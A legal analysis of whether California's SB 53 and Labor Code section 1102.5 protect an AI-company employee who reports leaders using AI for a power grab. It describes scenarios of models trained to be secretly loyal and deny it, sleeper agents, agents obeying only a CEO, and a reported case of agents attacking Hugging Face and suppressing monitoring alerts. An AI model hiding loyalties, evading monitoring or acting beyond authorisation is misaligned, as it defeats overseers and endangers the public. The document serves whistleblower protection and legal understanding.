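# Does California's SB 53 protect an employee who reports a power grab by the leaders of a frontier AI company?

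## What a leadership power grab is, and what SB 53 protects

California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) regulates companies that train the largest AI models. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, and the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's summary, *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), gives 1 January 2026 as the law's effective date. Two parts of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) matter to employees. The Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act ("the Act"), in the Business and Professions Code, requires these companies to disclose how they manage the gravest risks from their models and to report serious incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. It also bars them from making materially false or misleading statements about those risks. Sections 1107 to 1107.2 of the Labor Code forbid the companies from punishing certain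 employees who report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the Act.

A leadership power grab is an attempt by a company's executives or controllers to use its AI models to gain or keep power over the company, a market or a state without legitimate authority. It can be abrupt, like a coup, or it can be slow, like covert entrenchment, in which leaders secretly make themselves hard to remove or check, often without violence and sometimes without breaking a law. The slow form is harder for a whistleblower statute to address, because much of what an employee would see resembles ordinary management.

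### What an insider might see

*AI-Enabled Coups*, an April 2025 report by the research organisation Forethought, describes how one person or a small group could use AI to take control of a state. Forethought argues that even a dictator needs soldiers, civil servants and workers, and that this need spreads power through a society. AI systems that could do those people's work would remove that need. Forethought names three risk factors, and each has a version that could begin inside an AI company.

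One route to a power grab is a workforce of AI systems loyal to a single leader. In Forethought's scenario, a company builds a system to replace its senior engineers and trains it to follow any legal instruction. Some engineers ask for ethical constraints as well, but management refuses, arguing that these would hurt productivity. The system will then carry out instructions that are unethical but lawful, including some that could later enable a coup. An employee might see an order from the chief executive that the AI agents now doing the security team's work accept commands only from the chief executive's account.

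Another is secret loyalty, in which a model is trained to serve one person or group while appearing to serve its users. Forethought considers leaders within AI projects the greatest source of this risk, especially once obedient AI systems have replaced their staff. A chief executive could tell those systems to make the next generation of models secretly loyal. Those models would then build the same loyalty into their successors, which might eventually include military systems. Researchers had already built "sleeper agents", demonstration models that hide their goals until they can act on them, but no one had shown the whole chain. An engineer checking a training run might find data that teaches the model to favor an executive and to deny doing so, added on that executive's order and outside the usual review.

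The remaining factor is exclusive access to the strongest models. Only a few organisations, led by a small number of people, develop these models, and an executive could demand sole use of the best one for security or productivity reasons. For example, a researcher might learn that two executives, citing security, have kept a new model from everyone else and are asking it how to outmaneuver the board.

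None of these observations would prove a plot. Forethought points out that leaders have immediate reasons to want obedient systems, whatever they may intend later. It also recommends audits for secret loyalties and information security that even senior executives cannot bypass. The first sign an insider notices may be that someone has switched off such a safeguard. One route to a coup that Forethought describes is weapons research by AI systems, with no human workers "who might whistleblow". The automation that makes a power grab feasible also reduces the number of people who could report it, so a report is most likely to come early, when there is still little evidence.

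Forethought stresses that all three factors depend on AI capabilities far beyond those of April 2025. Its report assumes systems that surpass top human experts in fields such as weapons development, strategic planning and cyber offence, and the two factors that concern loyalty also require governments and armies to deploy such systems. AI has since moved closer to that level in cyber offence. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed against OpenAI in November 2026, alleges that in July hundreds of agents running on experimental OpenAI models attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, for about two and a half days. According to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), the Attorney General also cited OpenAI's own disclosure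 that agents it had deployed internally could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. These events bear on what models inside a laboratory can do, but they are not evidence of a power grab, because the state alleges that OpenAI lost control of its agents, not that an executive directed them. Forethought's threshold is for seizing a state, and a grab for control of the company or of one market would presumably require less capable AI.

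### What "protected" means

In employment law, a protected disclosure is a report that an employer may not punish someone for making. Under SB 53, a company may not use a rule, policy or contract to stop a covered employee from making a protected report, and it may not retaliate afterwards. A covered employee is one whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of certain serious incidents. The employee does not have to be right, but must have had "reasonable cause to believe" that the information revealed a danger or violation of the kind the law describes.

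The protection takes effect mainly in court. If a company dismisses a safety researcher a month after they make a report, the researcher must show, on the balance of probabilities, that unlawful retaliation contributed to the dismissal. The company must then prove by clear and convincing evidence, a heavier standard, that it would have dismissed the researcher anyway for legitimate, independent reasons. A court may order temporary relief while the case runs, and an appeal does not suspend that relief. When deciding whether to grant it, the court must consider the chilling effect on other covered employees. A researcher who wins may recover reasonable attorney's fees.

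SB 53 does not require the state to act on what the researcher reported, so an employee could keep their job and the plan could still go ahead. The Attorney General or the Office of Emergency Services "may transmit" covered employees' reports to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government or appropriate state agencies. An office that does so must "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets, public safety, the company's cybersecurity and national security. The public cannot obtain the report under California's public records law. SB 53 guarantees the employee a reply only from the company. A large developer must run an anonymous internal reporting channel and give the person who used it a monthly update on its own investigation.

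An official can still investigate a report that no statute protects, but the employee who made it has no defense against the employer.

That defense matters to the state because SB 53 depends heavily on insiders. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), a paper from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, objects that the law offers no systematic way to verify compliance and leaves enforcement to media reports, whistleblower tips and the Attorney General's suspicions. The group opposed SB 53 as a national model, so it had reason to emphasize the law's weaknesses, but the November complaint gives its objection some support. In the complaint, the California Attorney General alleges that OpenAI answered subpoenas with little more than public material and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications. OpenAI told the Associated Press that it had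 engaged constructively with the Attorney General's office and would continue to do so. If the state's account is even partly right, one well-placed employee may be able to reveal more than a subpoena would. Luskin's *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* (2025) criticized the statute soon after Newsom signed it, but credited it with recognizing that employees need a secure channel, protection when they report internally, and a posted notice of their rights.

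### Three grounds of protection

SB 53 never mentions concentration of power. The word "power" appears only in the phrase "computing power". In the bill's findings, the California Legislature expressed concern about catastrophic risks "from both malicious uses and malfunctions", such as AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of control.

A lawyer for the employee could use that passage to argue that the law covers a power grab. The examples follow the word "including", so the list is open, and an executive who trains a secret loyalty into a model is putting it to malicious use in any ordinary sense. The Legislature also told courts to construe the statute liberally to carry out its purposes. But courts use findings to interpret unclear provisions, not to add to a clear definition, and the definition of catastrophic risk has a closed list of incidents that does not include seizing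 power. An employee who reports a power grab therefore has to show that the plan also involves something the law names.

California law offers three grounds on which to do so:

- The danger ground, in section 1107.1(a)(1) of the Labor Code, protects a covered employee who reports that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety resulting from a catastrophic risk, which means roughly a risk of mass casualties or of more than $1 billion in property loss from one incident of a listed kind.
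- The transparency ground, in section 1107.1(a)(2), protects a covered employee who reports that the company has violated the Act, for instance by publishing a false account of how it controls its models.
- The general-law ground, in the older section 1102.5, protects any employee who reports a violation of a statute, rule or regulation, whether or not AI has anything to do with it.

An employee needs only one ground for protection, and the remedies are cumulative. SB 53 leaves section 1102.5 intact and expressly preserves the right of employees outside the covered class to use it to report a breach of the Act. It also forbids frontier developers from making contracts that prevent covered employees from making disclosures protected by section 1102.5.

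A lawyer would first check the employee's job and whom the employee plans to tell, because the danger and transparency grounds protect only covered employees and only reports to certain recipients. The lawyer would then ask whether the leaders' plan creates a catastrophic risk. If it doesn't, the next question is whether the leaders have broken one of the Act's transparency duties to carry out the plan or hide it. If they haven't, the lawyer would ask whether they have broken another law, such as one on fraud or computer intrusion. The last question is whether the employee's belief still counts as reasonable if it was early, partly wrong or mixed with other complaints.

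### The law in December 2026, and the companies it binds

SB 53 appears to be in force in December 2026. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report of 10 November with Scott Singer as lead writer, treats it as a law that California is now implementing. The threat to it is federal, because SB 53 says it does not apply where federal law preempts (overrides) it. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) lists the main federal attempts to override state AI laws over the past year: an executive order of December 2025 that set up a task force to sue states, a White House legislative framework, and a proposed Federal Trade Commission policy statement. None of these is a statute, and on 2 December *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith 2026) still described states as acting without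 comprehensive federal legislation.

A bill in Congress, H.R. 9925 (the FRONTIER Act), could change these protections. Broadband Breakfast reports that it would bar "new substantive obligations on artificial intelligence developers" in risk transparency, third-party auditing and incident reporting, though one of its sponsors, Lori Trahan, now wants state laws more protective than the bill to survive. If Congress displaced California's transparency duties, employees would have few violations of SB 53 left to report, so the law's protection for reporting them would cover less. Section 1102.5 would probably be less affected, because the bill exempts generally applicable law.

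SB 53 also does not apply where it "strictly conflicts" with the terms of a contract between a federal body and a frontier developer. That exception could matter if a company's leaders used government work to carry out a power grab. The bill has no comparable exception for conflicts with private agreements.

The wording of sections 1107 to 1107.2 dates from September 2025. An ordinary California statute passed in 2026 takes effect no earlier than 1 January 2027, so any change already in force most likely came through an urgency or budget measure. An employee about to report should check the current Labor Code for such changes and for amendments taking effect in January 2027.

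SB 53 contains no list of the companies it binds. It sets two tests instead:

| Status | Test |
|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose foundation model with more than 10^26 computing operations, counting later fine-tuning and other material modifications |
| Large frontier developer | Is a frontier developer and, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the preceding calendar year |

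The set of companies that count as frontier developers or meet the revenue test can change during 2026. A company can become a frontier developer on the day it starts a big enough training run, and the revenue test moves to a new year each January, so a count from the start of 2026 may be out of date by the end. OpenAI has come close to acknowledging that the law applies to it. When a watchdog group alleged in February that the company had breached SB 53 with its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex, a spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that OpenAI was "confident in our compliance with frontier safety laws, including SB 53." The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee called Anthropic "a frontier model developer" in its analysis of the bill, but that description isn't based on a ruling. Alphabet and Meta easily pass the revenue test, but whether they meet the computing test depends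 on training figures that the companies themselves hold.

The set of companies the law covers may change. Ziosi lists which companies such policies should cover among the design questions California faces at the start of implementation. By 1 January 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend to the Legislature whether to update the definitions, taking into account whether outsiders could verify that a company meets them. These recommendations don't change the law by themselves. From the same date, the Attorney General must publish an annual report with anonymized, aggregated information on covered employees' reports, so no official figures on how employees have used the new protection are due before then.

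The state's suit against OpenAI also does not settle how courts will read the Act. Its caption cites California's unfair-competition law and a Civil Code section on public nuisance, but does not name the Act. That does not rule out reliance on the Act, because unfair-competition claims can be based on violations of other statutes.

SB 53's ban on retaliation applies to every frontier developer, so a company's size matters less to an employee than whether it is a frontier developer. Only large frontier developers, however, must run an anonymous internal reporting channel and write, publish and follow a frontier AI framework, which sets out their protocols for managing catastrophic risk. Employees of smaller developers therefore have less to report on the transparency ground. If the founders of a smaller developer ignored their own voluntary safety protocols, an employee could not report that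 as a breach of the framework duty, though a materially false statement by the founders about catastrophic risk would still violate the Act.

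## Which employees are protected, and for reports to whom

The danger and transparency grounds protect only covered employees. Section 1107 of the Labor Code defines a covered employee as one "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents", and it lists four such incidents:

- Someone without authorization accesses, alters or copies out a model's weights (the numbers, set in training, that determine how it turns inputs into outputs), and this results in death, bodily injury, or damage to or loss of property.
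- A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit that behavior, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

The Act's own version of this list determines what companies must report to the Office of Emergency Services, and it counts theft of the weights only if the theft results in death or bodily injury. The Labor Code version also counts theft that results in property loss, with no minimum amount, so it covers employees who guard against thefts that would cost money but hurt nobody.

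### A common misreading

This part of the Labor Code uses the term "critical safety incident" only to define a covered employee. The term does not appear in section 1107.1, which sets out the reports that the law protects. The San Francisco Public Press treated these incidents as the things an employee may report. In a December 2025 investigation of the bill's late amendments, it wrote that whistleblowers had protection for only four types of critical safety incident, and that three of these required injury or death to have occurred already. Luskin raised a similar objection.

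The incidents therefore limit who may report, but those employees can report before any harm occurs. For example, an evaluator who tests whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon can report a catastrophic danger before anyone is hurt. The bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, told the Public Press that he thought protection applied "before or after" harm, and the bill's wording supports that reading.

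The list doesn't widen what an employee may report, either. *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by the legal research organisation LawAI, points out that the law does not protect a warning merely because it concerns the risk of a critical safety incident. A security engineer who reports that the weights are badly guarded must still connect the problem to a catastrophic danger or a breach of the Act, such as the company ignoring the security practices in its own published framework.

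### Who is "responsible for" these risks

SB 53 does not define what makes an employee "responsible for" these risks, and LawAI expects that a court may have to decide. On a broad reading, the phrase covers anyone whose duties help reduce one of the risks, which could be a large share of a laboratory's staff. On a narrow reading, it covers only the safety team, or only those members who work on catastrophic risk. LawAI thinks most employees whose work relates to AI safety are probably covered.

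The text gives the broad reading some support. "Addressing" a risk could loosely describe many jobs, and nothing requires it to be the employee's main duty. The Legislature's instruction to construe the law liberally also supports this reading. CEB's *Where Whistleblower Protections Fit Within California's TFAIA*, a guide for practicing lawyers, gives an engineer and a security analyst as examples of protected reporters, but it adds little support because it doesn't examine whether either meets the definition.

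However, section 1107.1 expressly mentions employees who are not covered, so the Legislature expected the definition to exclude part of the workforce. It had also narrowed the class in September 2025. The most defensible reading is probably a middle one, in which an employee qualifies if the company has given them a duty that bears on one of the four incidents, whatever team they belong to. Limiting the class to catastrophic-risk specialists is hard to reconcile with the item on stolen weights, which can involve a fairly modest loss.

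In practice, the company first decides which employees are covered. Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead Of California's Transparency In Frontier Artificial Intelligence* advises general counsel to identify their covered employees and send them notices. SB 53 lets a company either post a notice of rights in the workplace, with equivalent notice for new and remote staff, or send each covered employee a written notice every year and have them acknowledge it. An employee who has acknowledged a personal notice has good evidence that the company regarded them as covered. Not receiving one may discourage an employee from reporting, but they may still be covered, because the definition depends on the employee's responsibilities.

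### The people likely to notice a power grab

A safety evaluator who tests models for dangerous capabilities is a covered employee on either reading. An evaluator who tests whether models deceive their developer has nearly as strong a claim to coverage, and is also well placed to discover a secret loyalty. An evaluator who measures only product quality would have a weaker claim.

Whether a security engineer is covered depends on what they secure. An engineer who guards model weights is addressing the risk of unauthorized access to them, so would be covered under all but the narrowest reading. An engineer who secures laptops or the payroll system could be covered only under the broad reading, where LawAI suggests that any responsibility for information security might be enough. If the chief executive took sole command of the AI agents that do the security team's work, an engineer responsible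 for those agents would probably be covered, provided the agents protect the weights.

The training engineer is a harder case. An engineer who finds data that teaches a model to favor an executive may have been hired to make training runs faster and cheaper. If the job also includes screening data for hazards or running safety checks, the engineer helps to manage the risk. Otherwise, the engineer would have to argue that everyone who shapes a model's behavior shares responsibility for keeping it under control. A court might hesitate to accept that argument because it would cover nearly the whole technical staff. Written evidence of safety duties, such as a job description or a record of sign-offs, could decide the matter.

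An executive's assistant is almost certainly not a covered employee, despite having access to the executive's messages and calendar. The same is true of a government-sales manager who learns that the chief executive has promised an agency a model with undisclosed features, unless the manager's job includes reviewing dangerous uses by customers. Both can still use section 1102.5. The state's workplace notice on that section, *Whistleblower Protection Act*, defines an employee as "any person employed by an employer, private or public". They can therefore report the leaders' plan if it breaks a law, including SB 53, but neither is protected for reporting a plan that is dangerous but lawful.

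Another disadvantage of relying on section 1102.5 is that, according to Justia's *2024 California Code* (2024), it does not apply when an employer acts against someone for violating the confidentiality of trade secrets or lawyer-client communications. A company could invoke that exception if the sales manager handed over technical documents. Section 1107.1 has no equivalent exception for covered employees.

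SB 53 does not protect contractors, even if they do safety work. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), its analysis of the final bill, notes that the law does not protect third parties such as auditors and red-teamers, who attack a model to find its weaknesses. LawAI suggests that a contractor who works full-time for one company on a long contract could argue in court that they are really an employee. A worker from a staffing agency may be protected by section 1102.5 instead, because its definition of an employer includes a "client employer", roughly a business that uses workers supplied by a labor contractor.

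Sitting on a company's board does not make someone an employee, so neither section protects an outside director who alerts the Attorney General. A director who also works for the company might qualify through that job. LawAI understands these rules to cover only people whose employment contracts are governed by California law, which could exclude an evaluator in a company's London office.

### Who may receive the report

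The employee must also choose the right recipient. Sections 1107.1 and 1102.5 have different lists:

| Recipient | Danger and transparency grounds (section 1107.1) | General-law ground (section 1102.5) |
|---|---|---|
| California Attorney General | Yes | Yes |
| Federal authorities | Yes, but the term has no definition | Yes, if a government or law enforcement agency |
| A manager with authority over the employee | Yes | Yes |
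| A colleague with power to investigate | Only if also a covered employee | Yes |
| Office of Emergency Services | No | Yes |
| A member of Congress | Doubtful | Doubtful, unless for an official inquiry |
| The board | Probably as a body; doubtful for one director | Probably as a body; doubtful for one director |
| The press | No | No |

The Attorney General is the safest person outside the company to report to. Luskin found it unclear whether SB 53 means California's Attorney General or the federal one, but this should matter little. The law also protects reports to federal authorities, which include the federal Attorney General, and another part of it has California's Attorney General review covered employees' reports.

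Covered employees may also use the Attorney General's whistleblower hotline. The Assembly committee explains that officials must keep the identities of the caller and the employer confidential during the initial review, though its account mentions no such duty afterwards. LawAI's criticism that the external channels have no confidentiality requirement is therefore not quite right about the hotline. The hotline also takes calls about a corporation's breach of its fiduciary duties to shareholders, investors or employees. That describes many power grabs better than anything in SB 53, but calling the hotline doesn't by itself protect the employee, who still needs one of the three grounds.

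The Attorney General is already suing OpenAI and is monitoring AI companies' compliance with California law more broadly, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) for the latter. But LawAI observes that the Attorney General has no clear mandate to intervene when nobody has broken a law, and that no federal authority has established jurisdiction over catastrophic AI risks.

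From 1 January 2027, the Attorney General must send the Legislature and the Governor an annual report on these disclosures. It need not count reports that employees made only to their managers or to federal authorities, or reports from people outside the covered class, such as the executive's assistant. The Attorney General must leave out anything that would compromise an employee's confidentiality, a company's trade secrets or cybersecurity, public safety or national security. Because so few companies are involved, the annual report may contain little beyond totals, and a low total would not show that employees had few concerns.

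Employees are most likely to misjudge their protection when they report to the Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES). Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, the office's web page on the Act, links to a portal where members of the public can report critical safety incidents confidentially. Employees can use the portal, but section 1107.1 doesn't list the office as a recipient. An employee who reports a danger there is protected only if they have reasonable cause to believe that someone has broken a law, because section 1102.5 covers reports of legal violations to government agencies. The office must review incident reports from developers but may choose whether to review those from the public.

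Section 1102.5 protects a report to any employee with authority to investigate or correct the violation. Section 1107.1 protects a report to such a colleague only if the colleague is also a covered employee, which an internal auditor or human-resources investigator may not be. The board as a body probably counts as "a person with authority over" the employee, because it has authority over the whole company. A single outside director may not count, because one director usually can't give staff orders.

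Luskin and LawAI doubt that a member of Congress is a "federal authority". Luskin notes that the federal Sarbanes-Oxley Act expressly protects disclosures to members of Congress, which suggests that legislators name Congress when they want to include it. Section 1102.5 offers firmer protection when a congressional committee is already investigating, because it covers giving information to a "public body conducting an investigation, hearing, or inquiry."

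It is also uncertain whether reports to another state's officials are protected. According to Mondaq's *What AI Companies Need To Know About NY AG's Whistleblower Push*, New York's Attorney General, Letitia James, has invited workers at AI companies to file confidential complaints about unsafe or illegal conduct. Her office is not on section 1107.1's list of recipients, but it may qualify under section 1102.5, which refers to "a government or law enforcement agency" without limiting the phrase to California.

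Neither section protects a disclosure to the press, even when the danger is imminent. If an employee sends the same documents to a reporter and to the Attorney General and is then dismissed, the company can argue that the leak to the reporter was the reason.

### When the accused receives the report

Neither section excludes a recipient who is also the wrongdoer. A chief executive has authority over every employee, so a covered employee who confronts the chief executive about a suspected power grab has reported to someone on the list. The California Supreme Court held in *People ex rel. Garcia-Brower v. Kolla's* (2023) that, under section 1102.5, an employee can "disclose" information to someone who already knows it, and SB 53 uses the same verb. But the confrontation would warn the chief executive and reveal who knows about the plan, and employees don't have to report internally first.

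Large frontier developers must also give covered employees an anonymous way to report outside the chain of command, which the statute calls a "reasonable internal process". The company must provide monthly updates on the status of the investigation and any action it has taken. At least once a quarter, it must also share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors. If a report alleges wrongdoing by an officer or director, the company does not have to share the report or its response with that person.

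This exception frees the company from having to show the report to the accused officer, but it doesn't expressly forbid the company from doing so. A lawyer could argue that the exception would be pointless without an implied ban, and a court might agree. The company would reply that the Legislature would have written "shall not share" if it had intended a ban.

Each quarter, the company must still inform every officer and director whom the report does not accuse. A chief executive who is acting alone therefore can't lawfully hide the report from an independent board, although the board may wait up to three months to learn of it. The protection shrinks as the report accuses more leaders, and if it accuses all of them, the company has no duty to show it to any of them. An employee should name the officers they suspect, since a complaint about "leadership" leaves the company to decide whom the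 exception covers.

The rule is least reliable when the accused controls the staff who run the channel. LawAI warns that employees may not trust a channel run by in-house lawyers, who owe their duties to the company, or by an executive who could be the subject of a report. These staff could stall an investigation while sending a technically accurate update every month. They could also tell the chief executive about the report. The chief executive might be able to read it without asking anyone if the company's security systems are run by AI agents that obey only the chief executive's account.

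Anonymity may not protect an employee much. LawAI expects that companies will often be able to work out who made a report, and SB 53 does not expressly stop them from trying. If only three people have seen the suspicious training data, for example, leaving a name off the report does little to hide who sent it. An employee who is identified may then be unable to bring a retaliation claim, because LawAI notes that such a claim requires reasonable cause for the employee's belief, while using the anonymous reporting channel requires only good faith.

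Staff who resist the chief executive have uneven protection. Section 1102.5 forbids retaliation against an employee who refuses to take part in illegal activity. Giving a report to the officer it accuses is not clearly illegal, so the rule may not protect an employee who refuses to do it. An employee who refuses to help identify the reporter for punishment has a better case, because the punishment would be illegal.

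An employee could argue that a reporting channel is not "reasonable" if the person under investigation controls it, and any employee could report that defect under section 1102.5 as a violation of the Labor Code. However, the Attorney General could not seek the Act's penalties of up to $1 million for such a channel, because they apply only to breaches of the Act and the duty to provide the channel is in the Labor Code. A covered employee who suspects the chief executive therefore has good reason to go first to the Attorney General, whose staff the chief executive cannot dismiss.

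## Whether the plan poses a "catastrophic risk"

The danger ground is the only one of the three that protects a report when nobody has broken a law, so a covered employee will need it most when the leaders have been careful. It depends on how section 1107(a) of the Labor Code defines "catastrophic risk". The California Legislature used the term for a risk of mass casualties or a very large loss of property. The risk must be foreseeable and material, and it must be a risk that the company will "materially contribute" to the harm by developing, storing, using or deploying a foundation model. The harm must arise from a single incident in which a foundation model does one of three things:

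- It gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- With "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision", it carries out a cyberattack, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it.
- It evades the control of its frontier developer or user.

Under SB 53, the company's use of the model must "materially contribute" to the harm, but it need not be the only cause. This test is looser than the one in the law firm Goodwin's (2025) summary, which describes the definition as covering harm that a developer's use of a model "could cause". The looser test helps an employee who reports a power grab, because human accomplices would probably do part of the work.

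The Labor Code defines "catastrophic risk" in terms of a "foundation model". The Act's definition for its transparency duties is nearly identical but uses "frontier model", which must pass the Act's computing test. A foundation model must be trained on broad data, produce general-purpose output and be adaptable to many tasks, but there is no minimum amount of computing. The plan could therefore fall within the danger ground even if an executive at a frontier developer carried it out with a smaller, cheaper model.

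Courts normally assume that a legislature using different words meant different things. The Labor Code chapter uses the Act's definition of "foundation model", and the Act defines "frontier model" separately. The company might still argue that the difference in wording was a drafting accident, since the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed the exclusion of foundation models below the computing threshold among the bill's late changes. A narrow system trained only to steer drones would meet neither definition, because it isn't general-purpose.

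### How much harm, and from how many incidents

The incident must threaten to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or to cause more than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property. Applied to some plans that an employee might discover, those thresholds give these results:

| Harm the plan could foreseeably cause | Large enough? |
|---|---|
| One attack that kills 50 people | No |
| One attack that kills 51 people | Yes |
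| One attack that kills 30 people and seriously injures 25 others | Yes, on the natural reading |
| Five separate attacks that kill 40 people each | No |
| One attack that kills 40 people and destroys $900 million of property | No |
| A $1.2 billion fall in the value of a company's shares | No |
| One theft of $1.1 billion in money or equipment | Probably |
| One theft of $1.1 billion in shares | Uncertain |

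Deaths and serious injuries probably count toward the same total, because the threshold is a number of people who suffer either harm. SB 53 does not define "serious injury". An attack must meet either the threshold for harm to people or the one for property damage, so an attack that falls a little short of both does not qualify.

LawAI criticizes these thresholds because they imply that a risk of 49 deaths is not bad enough to report. It calls the figure of more than 50 unprecedented and notes that New York's whistleblower law covers significant harm to even one person. The criticism is fair, but the difference between 50 deaths and 51 will seldom decide a case about a violent plan, because the thresholds apply to a risk, which usually covers a range of outcomes. If an attack on a hospital network could foreseeably kill between 20 and 200 people, the upper part of that range may be enough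 to meet the threshold.

The single-incident rule will exclude more reports. On its own, the definition leaves some doubt about whether "arising from a single incident" applies only to property loss or also to deaths and injuries. The Assembly committee applied it to both, and the other reading would make every risk of more than 50 deaths catastrophic, regardless of what the model was doing. LawAI objects that a model could threaten hundreds of lives through separate channels and at different times without creating a reportable risk.

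SB 53 does not define "incident". If agents cut the power to five hospitals on one night as part of one operation, a court would probably treat that as a single incident. Five attacks over five months would be harder to describe as one incident, even if the same executive ordered them all. A single long attack, such as the one on Hugging Face in July, can still be one incident.

A gradual, secret power grab is hard to fit under this rule. Suppose that over two years a chief executive replaces the security staff with obedient agents, restricts access to the best model and uses it to outmaneuver regulators. Each step makes the next one easier, but none injures anyone. An employee would have to identify one event that the plan makes possible, such as an attack by the obedient agents, and explain how that event could cause enough harm to meet one of the law's thresholds.

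### Taking shares and lowering their value

Section 1107.2 of the Labor Code excludes "loss of value of equity" from damage to or loss of property. A $1.2 billion fall in a company's market value therefore doesn't count, even if a model caused it by breaking into the company's systems. Without the exclusion, almost any serious incident at a very large listed company could meet the property threshold because the company's share price fell.

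The exclusion for lost equity value may not cover stolen shares. Suppose agents working for a founder move $1.1 billion of other investors' shares into accounts that the founder controls. Those investors have lost the shares themselves, even if the shares later rise in value. An employee could argue that if the legislature had wanted to exclude this kind of theft, it would have written "loss of equity". The company would answer that the investors' loss can only be measured by the value of their equity, so the exclusion applies. The employee's argument is stronger, because the exclusion is probably meant to disregard price movements and the definition expressly includes theft.

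A founder who wants control of a company is more likely to dilute the other shareholders than to take their shares. If the company issues enough new shares to a friendly investor, the existing shareholders keep their shares, but each one is worth less and carries a smaller part of the vote. The fall in value is almost certainly an excluded "loss of value of equity", and the lost voting power has no obvious dollar value. The exclusion therefore leaves out much of what a power grab inside a company would involve.

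The Act defines property as "tangible or intangible property", but only for the Act's own purposes. The Labor Code chapter borrows three of the Act's other definitions but not this one. The company could therefore argue that the Legislature meant the chapter to cover only physical property, which would exclude money in a bank account or a copied set of model weights.

That argument is weak when the property taken is money. The Labor Code definition includes theft by false pretense, which often involves money, and the Assembly committee described the threshold as damage to "rights in money or property". A transfer of $1.1 billion out of a company's treasury is therefore probably large enough. A model would still have to carry out the theft without meaningful human supervision, and the theft would have to endanger public health or safety.

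### Weapons

The item on weapons does not require the model to act autonomously, so it applies even if an executive directs every step. A covered employee could report that the chief executive is having a model design a pathogen to threaten a government. The employee would not have to show that the chief executive intends to release the pathogen, because the item covers help with creating a weapon and the deaths could come from an accident.

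The help must be "expert-level". The Assembly committee contrasted a search engine, which might direct someone to information about known pathogens, with a frontier model that could guide a user through making a previously unknown one. The definition also excludes the risk from information that is publicly accessible in a substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model. An employee who reports original design work should therefore satisfy this part of the definition, but one who reports only that a model recited textbook chemistry will not.

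The weapons item covers only chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. If a chief executive uses a model to design a large fleet of drones carrying ordinary explosives, that item does not cover the work, even if the drones could kill thousands of people. The work might still fall under the item on crimes if a foundation model would later choose and attack targets without supervision.

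### One order, then weeks without supervision

A cyberattack, murder, assault, extortion or theft counts only if the model acts "with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". Most power grabs have a leader who gives orders, so this requirement may decide more cases than any of the numerical thresholds.

On LawAI's strict reading, the definition of "catastrophic risk" never covers a cyberattack, murder or theft that a model commits because a human directed it to, however large the scale. That reading is plainly right if an executive approves each target and tells the agents when to attack, but less clearly right if the executive gives an order and then leaves the agents alone.

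Suppose a chief executive tells the company's AI agents to gain control of a regional electric utility's network. For five weeks the agents steal passwords, break into control systems and prepare a blackout that would foreseeably kill more than 50 people. Nobody reads their logs or approves their actions.

The company would argue that the order was itself a human intervention, since nothing would have happened without it. It could add that the chief executive could stop the agents at any time, which is a form of supervision. The Assembly committee's explanation gives this reading some support. It said that the listed kinds of conduct reflect capabilities that used to require expert-level knowledge, and it linked the danger of crime by models to their "ability to operate with minimal or no human prompting". A crime ordered by an executive is an old problem that criminal law already deals with.

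The employee would answer that oversight, intervention and supervision all describe what humans do while the conduct is under way. The Legislature did not write "direction" or "instruction". A manager who assigns a job and then ignores it for five weeks has not supervised it, and "meaningful" suggests that the power to stop the agents isn't enough if no one uses it. The committee's phrase can also help the employee, because one order in five weeks is "minimal" prompting. The Legislature's findings mention malicious uses and AI-enabled hacking. If a single human order were enough to exclude an attack, the definition would not cover most malicious hacking, because a malicious user normally tells the model what to do.

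A chief executive who wanted human staff to attack a power company for five weeks would need people willing to do it, and any of them could refuse or report it. Agents remove that check, so the risk is greater than it was with earlier technology, which answers the committee's point about novelty. Together with the instruction to construe SB 53 liberally, these arguments make the employee's reading the better one when an order is followed by weeks of unsupervised activity. But LawAI's contrary reading is serious enough that an employee should not rely on this item alone.

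On the employee's reading, protection depends on how closely the leader follows the work. Daily reports and occasional corrections would probably count as meaningful supervision, while a dashboard that nobody opens probably would not. Oddly, a report about an executive who personally manages every stage of an attack has weaker protection than a report about one who delegates it, even though the first executive is no less dangerous.

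An employee could try to avoid that result by arguing that someone who watches a crime to make sure it succeeds provides no "meaningful" oversight. Elsewhere in SB 53, the Legislature uses "oversight mechanisms" for safeguards that a model might circumvent, which suggests that "oversight" means a check against harm. The company would reply that the definition requires oversight by a human but does not require that human to be honest or independent. The employee's argument is a fallback, though a court might accept it.

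Evidence about the agents' settings could matter as much as the order. Permission to run for weeks, deleted approval steps or disabled logging would suggest that nobody intends to supervise them. An instruction that the agents obey only the chief executive's account is more ambiguous, because it may mean that the chief executive intends to supervise them personally.

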